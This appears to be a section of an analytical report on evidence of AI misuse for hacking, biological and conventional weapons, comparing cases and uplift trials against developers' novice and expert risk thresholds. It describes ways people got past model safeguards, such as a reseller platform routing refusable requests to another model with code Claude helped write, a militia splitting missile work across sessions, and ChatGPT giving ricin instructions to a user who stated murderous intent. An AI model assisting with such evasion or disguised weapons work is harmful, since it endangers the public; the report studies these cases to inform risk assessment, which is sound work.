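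OpenAI's first condition for the Critical level for hacking is finding and using new flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Its second condition, entirely new attack strategies, is closer to a new technique. Google DeepMind's hacking threshold doesn't require anything new, since old methods would meet it if they caused enough additional harm.

None of the five cases clearly shows attackers using a model at OpenAI's Critical level. The Hunan group's agents found unknown flaws, but people had built the process and the laboratory, and the research covered a limited set of products. The operator of exploit_agent apparently removed people from the steps between finding a flaw and attacking it, but those flaws were already public. An attacker whose agents found unknown flaws and attacked them without people in between would come much closer to OpenAI's first condition. Nothing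 obvious prevents this, although unknown flaws are harder to find. Riley reports Google's view that attackers may prefer patched flaws because there is less code to search.

The Hunan group used weaker models than Anthropic's Fable and Mythos classes, so a similar group might be able to do more with the best models of late 2026 if it got past their safeguards.

The Hunan group is the most interesting case if the test is whether AI gave the attacker a new capability. People who can take apart a major security product and find several unknown flaws are scarce, like the specialist missing from Anthropic's hypothetical weapons team. If the group had no such person, Claude filled a similar gap. But Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, so even a well-documented case would not show that a model had crossed one of the company's thresholds.

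### Whether trained students belong to either tier

Anthropic identified two members of the Hunan group as undergraduates at a university's school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

They look like novices by Anthropic's definition of a basic background, since they had not finished the kind of degree it gives as an example. But that definition belongs to Anthropic's weapons threshold, and a computing student is much closer to professional hacking than a typical science graduate is to making a weapon. A fairer comparison might be a biology student who had worked at a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses and was applying for a job in a weapons program, whom few people would call a novice in the relevant sense.

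The students don't fit the expert tier either. Anthropic's weapons team includes recent PhD graduates of top programs, and nothing in its account of the students suggests comparable experience. Formal education is a poor measure of hacking skill, though, since some very good hackers have no degree. The interview shows that one student hoped to do this work for a living, but not that an employer thought the student was ready.

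People at this level may have a lot to gain from AI. They know enough to set up a lab, give an agent a sensible task and recognize a false result, which many of the beginners in Talos's logs could not do. But they lack the years of practice that finding flaws in a security product used to take. Neither of the frameworks' two descriptions covers them, although far more people have this kind of training than an expert's.

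The Hunan case would be strong evidence for this if the students did the flaw research themselves, but they may not have. The group had other members, whose backgrounds Anthropic did not describe, and it ran several projects at once. A veteran may have led the search for flaws while the students did easier work. In that case, AI made an expert more productive and let the students take part in an operation they could not have run alone.

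## Who has used AI for biological and conventional weapons work

Developers wrote the novice and expert tiers chiefly with biological and chemical weapons in mind, but there is much less public evidence about AI misuse for those weapons than for hacking. Until September 2026, hardly any of it came from AI companies. That month, Anthropic described five biological cases in the same report that covered hacking operations. It wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously shared public evidence that people might be misusing its services to develop biological weapons.

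The people in these cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them in danger. All of them got around the controls that block access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

### The five biological cases

| Subject | User and institution | Help from Claude | Model | Effect of the classifiers |
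|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Apparently civilian virologists, planning work at a military institute | Refused on a grant application; later, editing | Unstated | Blocked the application, but not the later editing |
| Avian influenza | Researcher with a credible institution | Study design, data analysis, editing | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
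| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Customer of a reseller, applying for a state-associated laboratory | A complete grant application | Opus 5 | Did not block it |
| Animal venoms | Researcher in a state-supported program | A catalog of venom compounds and software to optimize them | Unstated | Largely none |
| Toxins | Researcher in a national program | Redesigning toxins by computer; progress reports | Unstated | Largely none |

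The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The virus causes fever and severe pain that can last for weeks or months. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Such work can lead to better vaccines but can also make a virus more harmful. Anthropic investigated further because the applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the research at a military institute.

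That led investigators to the unauthorized platform whose operator returned within days of a ban. It served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with civilian or military affiliations. The platform's developers knew these customers disliked refusals, so they routed sensitive requests to a competitor's model. After the ban, they also wrote a test that failed if any request Claude would normally refuse reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers had presented the job as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

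The classifier therefore worked as intended, but we don't know how much that affected the research. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not disclose which other model the platform used or whether that model answered. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of the results, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain.

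The influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic judged that the project was at a very early stage but that the group probably had physical samples of the virus. Anthropic's stronger models block requests about making pathogens more capable of causing a pandemic, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and switched to Haiku 4.5 only when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.

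Anthropic described the help in this case as primarily clerical, which is a little surprising because the tasks included designing the study and deciding which experiments mattered most. Anthropic based its judgment on a detailed reading of the messages and noted that neither model could do biology at an expert's level. Claude's suggestions about the design may have been no better than the researcher's own, but outsiders can't tell without the messages.

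Claude seems to have done the most in the orthopoxvirus case. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted an entire application, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistics and contingency plans. The customer was one of more than a dozen who shared the reseller's account. The classifier let the work through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although knowing how to weaken a virus can also help someone strengthen one.

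In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic's classifier mostly did not intervene, by design. It is meant to keep known weapons from novices, and these researchers were studying new compounds that do not spread from person to person. The venom researcher wanted to develop painkillers and antidepressants, but the catalog also covered compounds that paralyze. The toxin researcher told Claude to describe some of the toxins and proteins vaguely in quarterly reports to the program.

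Press coverage sometimes made the findings of Anthropic's 30-day search of state-linked activity sound more alarming than they were. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described all of the roughly 35 research efforts as potentially concerning, although most were ordinary civilian science. The search also provides no evidence about novices, because amateurs working alone have no state institution and it would have missed them.

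### Inferring intent from dual-use research

These cases look suspicious largely because the scientists hid their locations, used resellers and sometimes described their work vaguely. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that this could reflect a wish for secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons program, or an effort to get the best tools for their research. A second expert, who asked to remain anonymous, thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers getting around an access block to obtain the same help as colleagues in the United States and Europe.

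Disguising one's location is weak evidence of weapons work, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 100 virologists in a blocked country use Claude, and two of them work for a secret weapons program. All 100 have to disguise their location, so catching one of them doing it leaves the chance that they work on weapons at 2%. Suppose also that both weapons scientists are at military institutes, along with 18 of the others. Learning that a user belongs to such an institute raises the chance to 10%. That would justify an investigation, but the user would still most likely be innocent.

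The vague progress reports are harder to explain as a way around the block, because Claude evidently had enough information for Anthropic to work out what the researcher was studying. The vagueness would mainly have affected the people who read the reports. People running a weapons program might want that, as might a scientist worried about a rival publishing first.

Two former officials who read Anthropic's report before its release were more alarmed. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, who oversaw chemical and biological defense at the Pentagon under President Obama, as calling the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers." Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought the findings supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using advanced AI to improve their chances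 of making dangerous pathogens. Anthropic was far more cautious than Weber. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz only that gain-of-function research at a military institution was concerning.

Koblentz thought the cases were not enough to conclude that a secret weapons program existed. All the pathogens occur naturally and threaten public health somewhere, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself, and the American military also funds research on infectious diseases. To judge whether research belonged to a weapons program, he would want to know the scientists' publication record, the institution's affiliations, the source of the money, and any other evidence that the country had such a program. Anthropic has some of this information, but it withheld the names, so nobody outside the company can look up the rest.

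Weber also argued that AI companies should deny researchers in Russia, China and North Korea access to the most capable models, regardless of any individual scientist's intent, because he believes these countries still develop prohibited biological weapons. If even one in fifty of these researchers contributed to a weapon, the harm might outweigh the lost benefit to the other 49. But such a rule also slows down people trying to treat diseases in the countries where those diseases spread, and they may well turn to other models, as the customers of the chikungunya platform did.

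Anthropic concluded that no filter can separate legitimate research from weapons work by looking at requests alone, because a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher may ask for exactly the same thing. It wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only through programs that check who the user is. Judging institutions instead of requests would help with an anonymous account on a reseller's platform, but much less with a respectable laboratory whose government plans to use its results for weapons.

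### Why the scientists fit neither tier

These scientists are clearly not novices as OpenAI and Anthropic define the term, which is someone with only a basic technical background. At least some of them seem to have had live viruses, laboratory animals or high-containment facilities before they used AI. The venom and toxin researchers also easily got past Anthropic's safeguards against novices.

The expert tier is a closer match in skills and equipment. A state virology laboratory could easily have the money and recent PhDs of the hypothetical team in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. But that team also wants to use a weapon and gets rare expertise it lacks from the model, and the published cases don't establish either point.

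If Claude came up with the hypothesis in the orthopoxvirus application, and it was a promising one that nobody in the laboratory would have had, Claude gave the applicant something like a novel capability. If the applicant supplied the idea, Claude saved a few weeks of tedious work writing the proposal. Anthropic lists the hypothesis among the things Claude drafted but does not explain where the idea came from. We also don't know whether a competent reviewer would have funded the proposal.

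The influenza case is even less informative about the expert tier. It involved only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models fell well short of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models, so the case is little evidence of how much Opus 5 or Fable would help the same researcher.

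A user's intent matters less for judging what a model can do than for judging whether a dangerous user exists. If Claude helps a scientist solve a problem they were stuck on, that is equally good evidence of the model's ability whether the scientist is innocent or making weapons. Companies could therefore learn about expert uplift from thousands of ordinary biologists, who have no reason to hide and might be willing to explain what they could have done alone. But those biologists can't show that a hostile team wants the same help. The five cases, which were meant to show that, are about what one would expect from either a well-disguised weapons program or normal virology in a country where Claude is unavailable.

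### The missing novices

No novice appears in any of the five cases, though many experts worry more about less skilled people. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The respondents thought the main threat was that AI would lower the barrier for less skilled actors and states. Their answers are informed forecasts rather than reports of observed cases.

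Novices may be missing from the reports because there are so few of them. Most people don't want to cause an epidemic, and most of those who do would soon run into practical trouble. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* cites scientists who caution that making a viable virus takes specialized knowledge, equipment and repeated hands-on work. But that difficulty doesn't explain why novices would never ask AI for help.

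In July 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had detected hundreds of users asking ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes the story, whose sources included current and former employees of AI companies. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers accurate enough to be deadly. A high school student could follow the instructions. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities.

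The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025, because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, and lowered the rating that fall. If the first rating was right, these conversations are evidence that could test the novice tier, since they show what untrained people did with a model at that risk level. OpenAI has not published them as a misuse case. Its summary of its reporting since February 2024 mentions scams, hacking, influence operations and authoritarian governments, but gives no biological example.

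The number doesn't show that hundreds of people were planning attacks. OpenAI told the *Journal* that most of the questions were about poisons, and poisoning people is a different crime from starting an epidemic. Some of the users were presumably curious, writing a thriller or testing whether the chatbot would refuse. If 500 people asked, 100 of them about biological weapons, and one in twenty of those 100 was serious, there would be five serious users, possibly none with any laboratory training. Pearl's account doesn't include the users' backgrounds or how long they persisted, so we can only guess how many were serious or trained.

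At least one user did state a purpose. *“부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절* (김, 2026), a South Korean newspaper's account of the same investigation, reports that early in 2026 someone asked ChatGPT how to make ricin, a highly toxic substance, and said it was to kill their parents. ChatGPT gave detailed instructions. Klein's remark that nobody announces a plan like a comic book villain seems true of the cases his team found interesting, but not of every user.

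A company can still see a novice whom its safeguards block. Anthropic opened its chikungunya investigation because of a block, and it could have followed up a blocked amateur in the same way. Perhaps it has. A classifier that blocks the first question may well put off a casual user, and it leaves investigators with a single alarming sentence instead of weeks of conversation. Safeguards most completely hide the users who give up on Claude and ask elsewhere. Inc. mentions a radio station's test in January 2026 in which another company's chatbot gave instructions for several chemical and biological poisons.

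Published reports probably lack such cases mostly because companies select which ones to include. This is almost certain for OpenAI, since the public learned of hundreds of users from a newspaper. Anthropic chose harmless-looking research for its biological cases. It also wrote that if all dangerous users were open about their aims, it would report them to the authorities. A company might not want to publicize a case that the police were still investigating. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a similar process, in which staff review flagged conversations for signs of real violence and refer some of them to law enforcement. The company told the *Journal* that it refers users whose questions point to a credible real-world danger, which implies that it considered none of the hundreds credible.

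Google's misuse reports cover hackers, propagandists and the tools they use, not weapons work. Anthropic said it knew of no earlier disclosure from any company, which presumably includes Google. Gounder notes that no American law required Anthropic to publish its cases. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company for doing so but was troubled that the whole effort was voluntary.

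### Poisons and bombs in police and court records

Criminal cases provide evidence that depends less on what the companies choose to report, because the police usually find the chat logs after they already have a suspect. These records are also biased, because they cover people who attacked someone or got caught preparing to. Many of the statements below are allegations that no court has yet tested.

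The case most like the novice tier comes from India. In November 2025, police in Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old doctor from Hyderabad who had allegedly been making ricin in a home laboratory. Deccan Chronicle's *NIA charges three in ISIS bioterror plot* reports that investigators later charged him and two other men with conspiring to poison people in public places, guided by foreign handlers linked to the Islamic State. According to Inc., *The Indian Express* reported that officials had recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history.

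The doctor's general medical degree is a fair example of the basic background that OpenAI's High threshold assumes. He apparently had no special training in weapons. If the charges are true, he also had the intent that Anthropic's virologists may have lacked, so people with roughly this combination of background and intent do exist. ChatGPT's contribution is much less clear because the available accounts do not describe the conversations. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* reported soon after the arrest that investigators were still trying to find out how pure the poison was and how he meant to use it. Ricin doesn't spread from person to person, so it is poorly suited to causing thousands of deaths.

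In another toxin case, police arrested a woman in Charlotte, North Carolina, in October 2025 on suspicion of trying to poison her husband. According to an affidavit cited in NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband*, she had looked up the effects of ricin and two poisonous plants. A chatbot makes this research quicker than it was with library books, but poisoning one person is not an attack with a weapon of mass destruction.

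Most of the other cases involve explosives, which are outside the biological and chemical thresholds, but these cases show what untrained people ask for when they want to hurt others. The man who blew up a truck in Las Vegas on January 1, 2025, had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to Michigan Public (2025). The local sheriff called the use of AI a "game-changer." But the questions were modest, and the bomber was not a beginner with weapons, since he was a serving Green Beret, a member of the US Army's special forces.

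The 25-year-old who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May is a better candidate. The attack killed him, injured many others and destroyed the clinic. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites records from an AI chat application showing that he had researched how to make a powerful explosion. But three days after that research, a man who shared his extremist views came to stay for two weeks, and the two ran experiments in the bomber's room and garage. Prosecutors allege that this man also supplied large amounts of the raw material. The bomber had this help and several months to practice, so he might have managed without the chatbot.

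On Long Island, prosecutors accused a 55-year-old man of using AI tools to find chemicals and instructions for bombs. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1160* records that he allegedly built seven and took them to Manhattan, where he left five on a rooftop. He was careless enough to write to President Trump on X about dropping a bomb on New York, and the authorities arrested him after a strange Instagram post, according to news coverage in the same database. If the account is right, AI helped someone with no obvious training produce several devices, but it's unclear whether they would have worked as he intended.

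A suspect in the car bombing at Delhi's Red Fort, which killed 11 people, falls somewhere between novice and expert. According to Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026), Indian investigators say he used ChatGPT to research explosive rockets and then tested devices in a forest. He was the "in-house engineer" of an Al-Qaeda offshoot. Someone in that role probably knew more than the average member, though his title does not show whether he learned engineering at a college or on the job.

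Chat logs will turn up in more of these cases simply because so many people use chatbots. A suspect's questions to a chatbot about explosives are as incriminating as a search history, but they don't by themselves show that AI made a difference. Novices can evidently get instructions without a chatbot, and those instructions don't always work. The attacker who killed people with a truck in New Orleans on the same day as the Las Vegas explosion had also planted homemade bombs, which did not go off. The Justice Department's *Sweet Springs Missouri Man Indicted* links their design to instructional videos that another man had allegedly posted online.

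Armed groups have also asked chatbots for practical advice. Pearl recounts a *New York Times* report that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, consulted a chatbot about modifying motorcycles to jump and, after a lot of practice, used them in a successful attack. Pearl thought a good book on motocross would probably have helped them as much, and that may be right. An outside observer looking for weapons research could have missed the request because it was about motorcycles.

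### Conventional weapons

The people in Anthropic's six conventional weapons cases were mostly professionals, and their purposes were much easier to recognize than the biologists'. Three cases were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. None of the weapons thresholds covers this kind of work, but the cases show what people who already build weapons want from AI.

Two of the users had Claude do office work. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had it find middlemen in China and Hong Kong who could obtain European goods, and write to suppliers without revealing the real customer. Using tools that operate a web browser, Claude also collected prices and merged spreadsheets, replacing much of a clerk's work. Each request looked like ordinary commerce, but the manager had also asked for briefings that openly described the plan as a way to evade European trade controls. In China, an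 editor who led a team of three used Claude to gather public information about foreign directed-energy weapons (which use microwaves or similar beams) and their suppliers, for reports to senior party, military or security officials.

Four groups used Claude to work directly on weapons. One Chinese user, probably associated with a defense manufacturer, worked on a system to intercept torpedoes. Claude drafted a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, then played a hostile reviewer so the user could improve the next draft. Another user, whom Anthropic linked to Chinese military research institutes, built software for planning how to jam radars and suppress air defenses. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

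The dual-use potential of that scenario is obvious, as is that of the Russian drone project, whose software could choose human targets and give the command to detonate without a person's approval. Anthropic thought the developers were a small freelance team with ties to a regional university, not a state organization. They used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. They loaded some of the drone code onto real circuit boards, though Anthropic did not report that they had flown a swarm.

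In all four cases, Anthropic found that the users already had access to the hardware they were working on and expertise in it. This suggests that Claude mainly made them more productive. The Yemeni case comes closest to an exception. A group in the north of the country, which Volz identifies from the context as part of the Houthi militia, was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometers, and a family of other missiles. It used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write guidance software. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code and another checking it.

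Claude may have given the group expertise it could not have hired, since programmers who can write missile guidance software are presumably scarce in northern Yemen. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes this sort of gap in expertise, but here the weapon was a rocket instead of a pathogen. If the group could have hired such programmers, Claude made a familiar kind of work faster and cheaper. Anthropic did not report whether the group had tried to recruit any.

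The group's results appear to have been poor. It test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many of their requests, but the group hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions so that no single conversation would reveal it. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had also built a set of simulation tools that run offline, without Claude.

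## What attackers could have done without AI

The group in Yemen may have used Claude to write missile software that it could never have written alone, or it may have finished the same work a few months sooner. Finding out would require watching the same people over the same months without Claude, which is impossible. Misuse reports contain only what happened with the model, so investigators have to estimate what would have happened without it. Both tiers depend on this estimate, because the model is not what makes an attacker dangerous if they would have succeeded anyway.

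### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic estimates uplift in its hacking cases from speed, scale and depth, which roughly mean how fast the attackers worked, how many victims they could handle, and how far they got into each one. Chat logs record only what attackers did with AI. For example, one ShinyHunters affiliate went from a stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. To measure the uplift in speed, an investigator also needs to know how long the same person would have taken without AI.

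Anthropic often fills this gap by estimating the human labor that Claude replaced. It wrote that people producing Russian state-media content achieved output that would normally require a team of trained editorial staff. In the torpedo case, it wrote that the user had shortened the development timeline, but it did not give the original or the new length.

Uplift depends on what an attacker would have done without AI, as well as on how much labor the AI replaced. Suppose one propagandist at a state broadcaster writes as much with Claude as six would without it. If the broadcaster would otherwise have hired five more writers, its audience would have received the same propaganda, and Claude only saved five salaries. If it would have hired nobody, Claude multiplied the propaganda by six. A state broadcaster can usually hire people, while a lone hacktivist usually can't, so the same saving in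 labor could add very different amounts of harm.

In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that Claude had helped much less than a stronger Claude model would have. This compares two AI models, so it doesn't show what the user could have done without AI.

The risk scores for the 832 banned accounts also lack a comparison with what each person could have done without AI. Guru and colleagues gave up to 35 of the 100 points for the model's ability to enable the requested harm and for the way the person used it, with coding agents and direct programming access scoring highest. An expert who could easily have written a program alone might therefore get the same points for requesting it as a beginner who couldn't have. So the weak link between score and skill doesn't show whether experts or beginners gained more from Claude.

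### How well specialists guess

We can check how good people are at this kind of judgment. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a trial to test whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict, before seeing the results, how many novices would complete three core tasks with and without AI (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists.

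| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, mainly because they overestimated how many beginners would succeed with only the internet, which they put at nearly a third. Perhaps people who have worked in laboratories for years forget how hard the basics were. The gap between their two medians was ten percentage points, not much larger than the superforecasters' eight. Each group was small, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

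Misuse investigators have an advantage over these forecasters because they can read what a person asked and how that person responded to the answers. But the investigators have to guess what a stranger could have done without AI, and unlike the forecasters, they never find out whether they were right.

### One breach with two baselines

Even a perfect investigator would have to decide what "without AI" means. The French-speaking hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Suppose this person would have broken into two with only the skills and tools of a year earlier, and into 11 with free attack software running a free AI model. The figures of two and 11 are invented, but the free software exists, and the hacktivist used some of it.

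The uplift is 12 organizations compared with the hacktivist's own past, while Claude's uplift over the free tools is three. The first number is the right one for judging whether AI has made this person a serious threat. The second is the number of victims that would have been safe if Anthropic had banned the hacktivist on the first day, assuming the hacktivist would have switched to the free tools.

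As free models improve, the extra harm an attacker can do with any one company's model may shrink toward zero while the attacker becomes more dangerous every year. The fixed baselines in the safety frameworks, such as the tools available in 2021, avoid this problem.

A person's own past is also an imperfect baseline, because people can improve without AI. If the hacktivist would have learned enough in a year to break into five organizations without AI, the uplift would be nine organizations instead of 12.

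### Novices in a laboratory

In a randomized trial, researchers assign participants by chance to work with or without AI, so that the two groups are alike on average. The group without AI then shows roughly what the other group would have done without it. The trial can't show what any one person would have done, but it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of what that person could have managed.

Active Site ran the largest trial of novices in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people four hours each weekday in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. About four fifths were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many of them resembled the novices in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks.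 The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology.

Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the virus was one that researchers commonly use as a harmless carrier of genes. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants got safety training but no instruction in how to do the tasks, and had to work out which materials they needed.

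Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a huge effect, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

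AI seemed to help with parts of the work. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The tasks comprised 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the low success rates became clear, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but the result is consistent with a modest benefit.

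The models often gave wrong answers when participants asked them to choose materials or analyze DNA sequences. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but these were correct about as often as requests from people without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to hold the equipment. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. An attacker's own account of how much a chatbot helped may be just as unreliable.

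Real weapons work would be harder than the trial. Participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials without attracting attention, or combine the separate tasks into one project, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. But five people completed the core tasks without AI, working half days for eight weeks. Evidently, a few novices with a good laboratory and enough time can do this part without a model, so a model would give them no uplift on it.

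### Written answers and plans

Novices gain far more from AI when the task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems, including questions about virology and longer programming tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests experts had taken. Only ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, were given the written and multiple-choice questions, so the result may depend a good deal on who they were.

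The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with their help, so in those cases a novice could have done better by copying the model's answer. This may explain much of the difference from Active Site's trial, because a written test requires only an answer, while in a laboratory somebody still has to carry it out and notice when something goes wrong.

Developers' own trials have mostly graded written plans too. In 2024 OpenAI had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students work on tasks related to creating a biological threat. With a version of GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic tested novices in 2025 and found a mild benefit, but even the novices' best plan had mistakes that would have made it fail. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level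 biologists with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. That gain was significant, though no plan was completely workable.

So the clearest recent gain in planning went to people who were already trained, which makes it more relevant to the expert tier. A plan that looks good may still fail in a laboratory, and there are no comparable laboratory trials with experts. METR (2026), a research organization that took part in Active Site's trial, explains that such trials would be much harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at new research is harder to define than success at an established method, and the results could be dangerous.

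### Hacking with chatbots and with agents

Britain's AI Security Institute commissioned a similar trial on hacking from RAND, an American research institute. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) divided 157 people into a group with AI and a group without it. Some were novices and others had technical backgrounds. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three simulated attacks, each made up of linked challenges. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

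Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants who finished by five. Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant, so the results only weakly suggest that novices benefit more.

AI helped novices most on the opening questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave novices some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it improved their work at every stage. If criminals respond the same way, AI could increase the number of people who seriously try to hack something, even if most of them still get stuck later.

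Among novices who completed a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without it. For technical participants, the figure was 1.4 times. Neither difference was statistically significant. These figures may understate how much time AI saves. If AI helped some weaker participants finish who would otherwise have failed, their times would have lowered the AI group's average speed.

Refusals also slowed participants down. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. The trial was closer to ordinary misuse in this respect than Active Site's trial, which ran with the classifiers off.

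RAND published these results on May 28, 2026, and less than a month later published a follow-up that made them look outdated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in less than an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge, and mostly stepped in only when a process froze. In the earlier study, people using chatbots from August 2025 had eight hours, and nearly all of them failed the harder challenges.

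The researchers ran the agent themselves in the follow-up, which was not a randomized trial. A complete beginner might have struggled to install the agent, although a chatbot could help with that. In at least one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had left on the target system. But these problems seem too small to explain a change from almost no successes to complete success.

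The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested seven models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The best attempt reached step 22, which covers about six of the 14 hours the institute estimated a human expert would need for the full attack. Multiplying the computing budget by ten improved results by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the operator, so a novice with money could buy some of the progress that used to require expertise.

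Other data suggest that skilled people still gain more from agents. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 worked without them. Experienced teams were much more productive with AI, but less skilled teams did worse with it. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways. The pattern resembles what Talos found in criminals' logs. Beginners may do badly when they try to direct an agent through work they don't understand, and better when the agent can do the whole job without them.

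### What the trials leave out

The people in these trials were volunteers. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and they attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. A criminal who expects a large ransom may work much harder, and for many months, but also has to hide from the police and is not given a free laboratory.

Real attackers can also choose their targets. Suppose a beginner with AI can break into one in every hundred systems. In a trial with three fixed targets, that person would almost always fail. On the internet, they could try 1,000 systems and expect to get into ten. The firewall attacker described by AWS similarly kept moving on to easier victims. Trials with fixed targets may therefore underestimate how much harm a slightly better hacker can do. This is less of a problem for trials of virus-making, because a novice doesn't have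 many easier versions of that task to choose from.

An average can also hide AI's effect on rare individuals. If AI enabled one extra novice in a thousand to make a virus, a group of 77 would have only about a 7% chance of including such a person. The frameworks address the rare person who has both the ability and the wish to kill, so a small average effect is not completely reassuring.

The trials' results also go out of date quickly. METR notes that companies released four new leading models while Active Site's trial was running. That trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use between trials, and thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can organize them. Adding another model to an existing trial costs relatively little.

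### Where a novice could become dangerous

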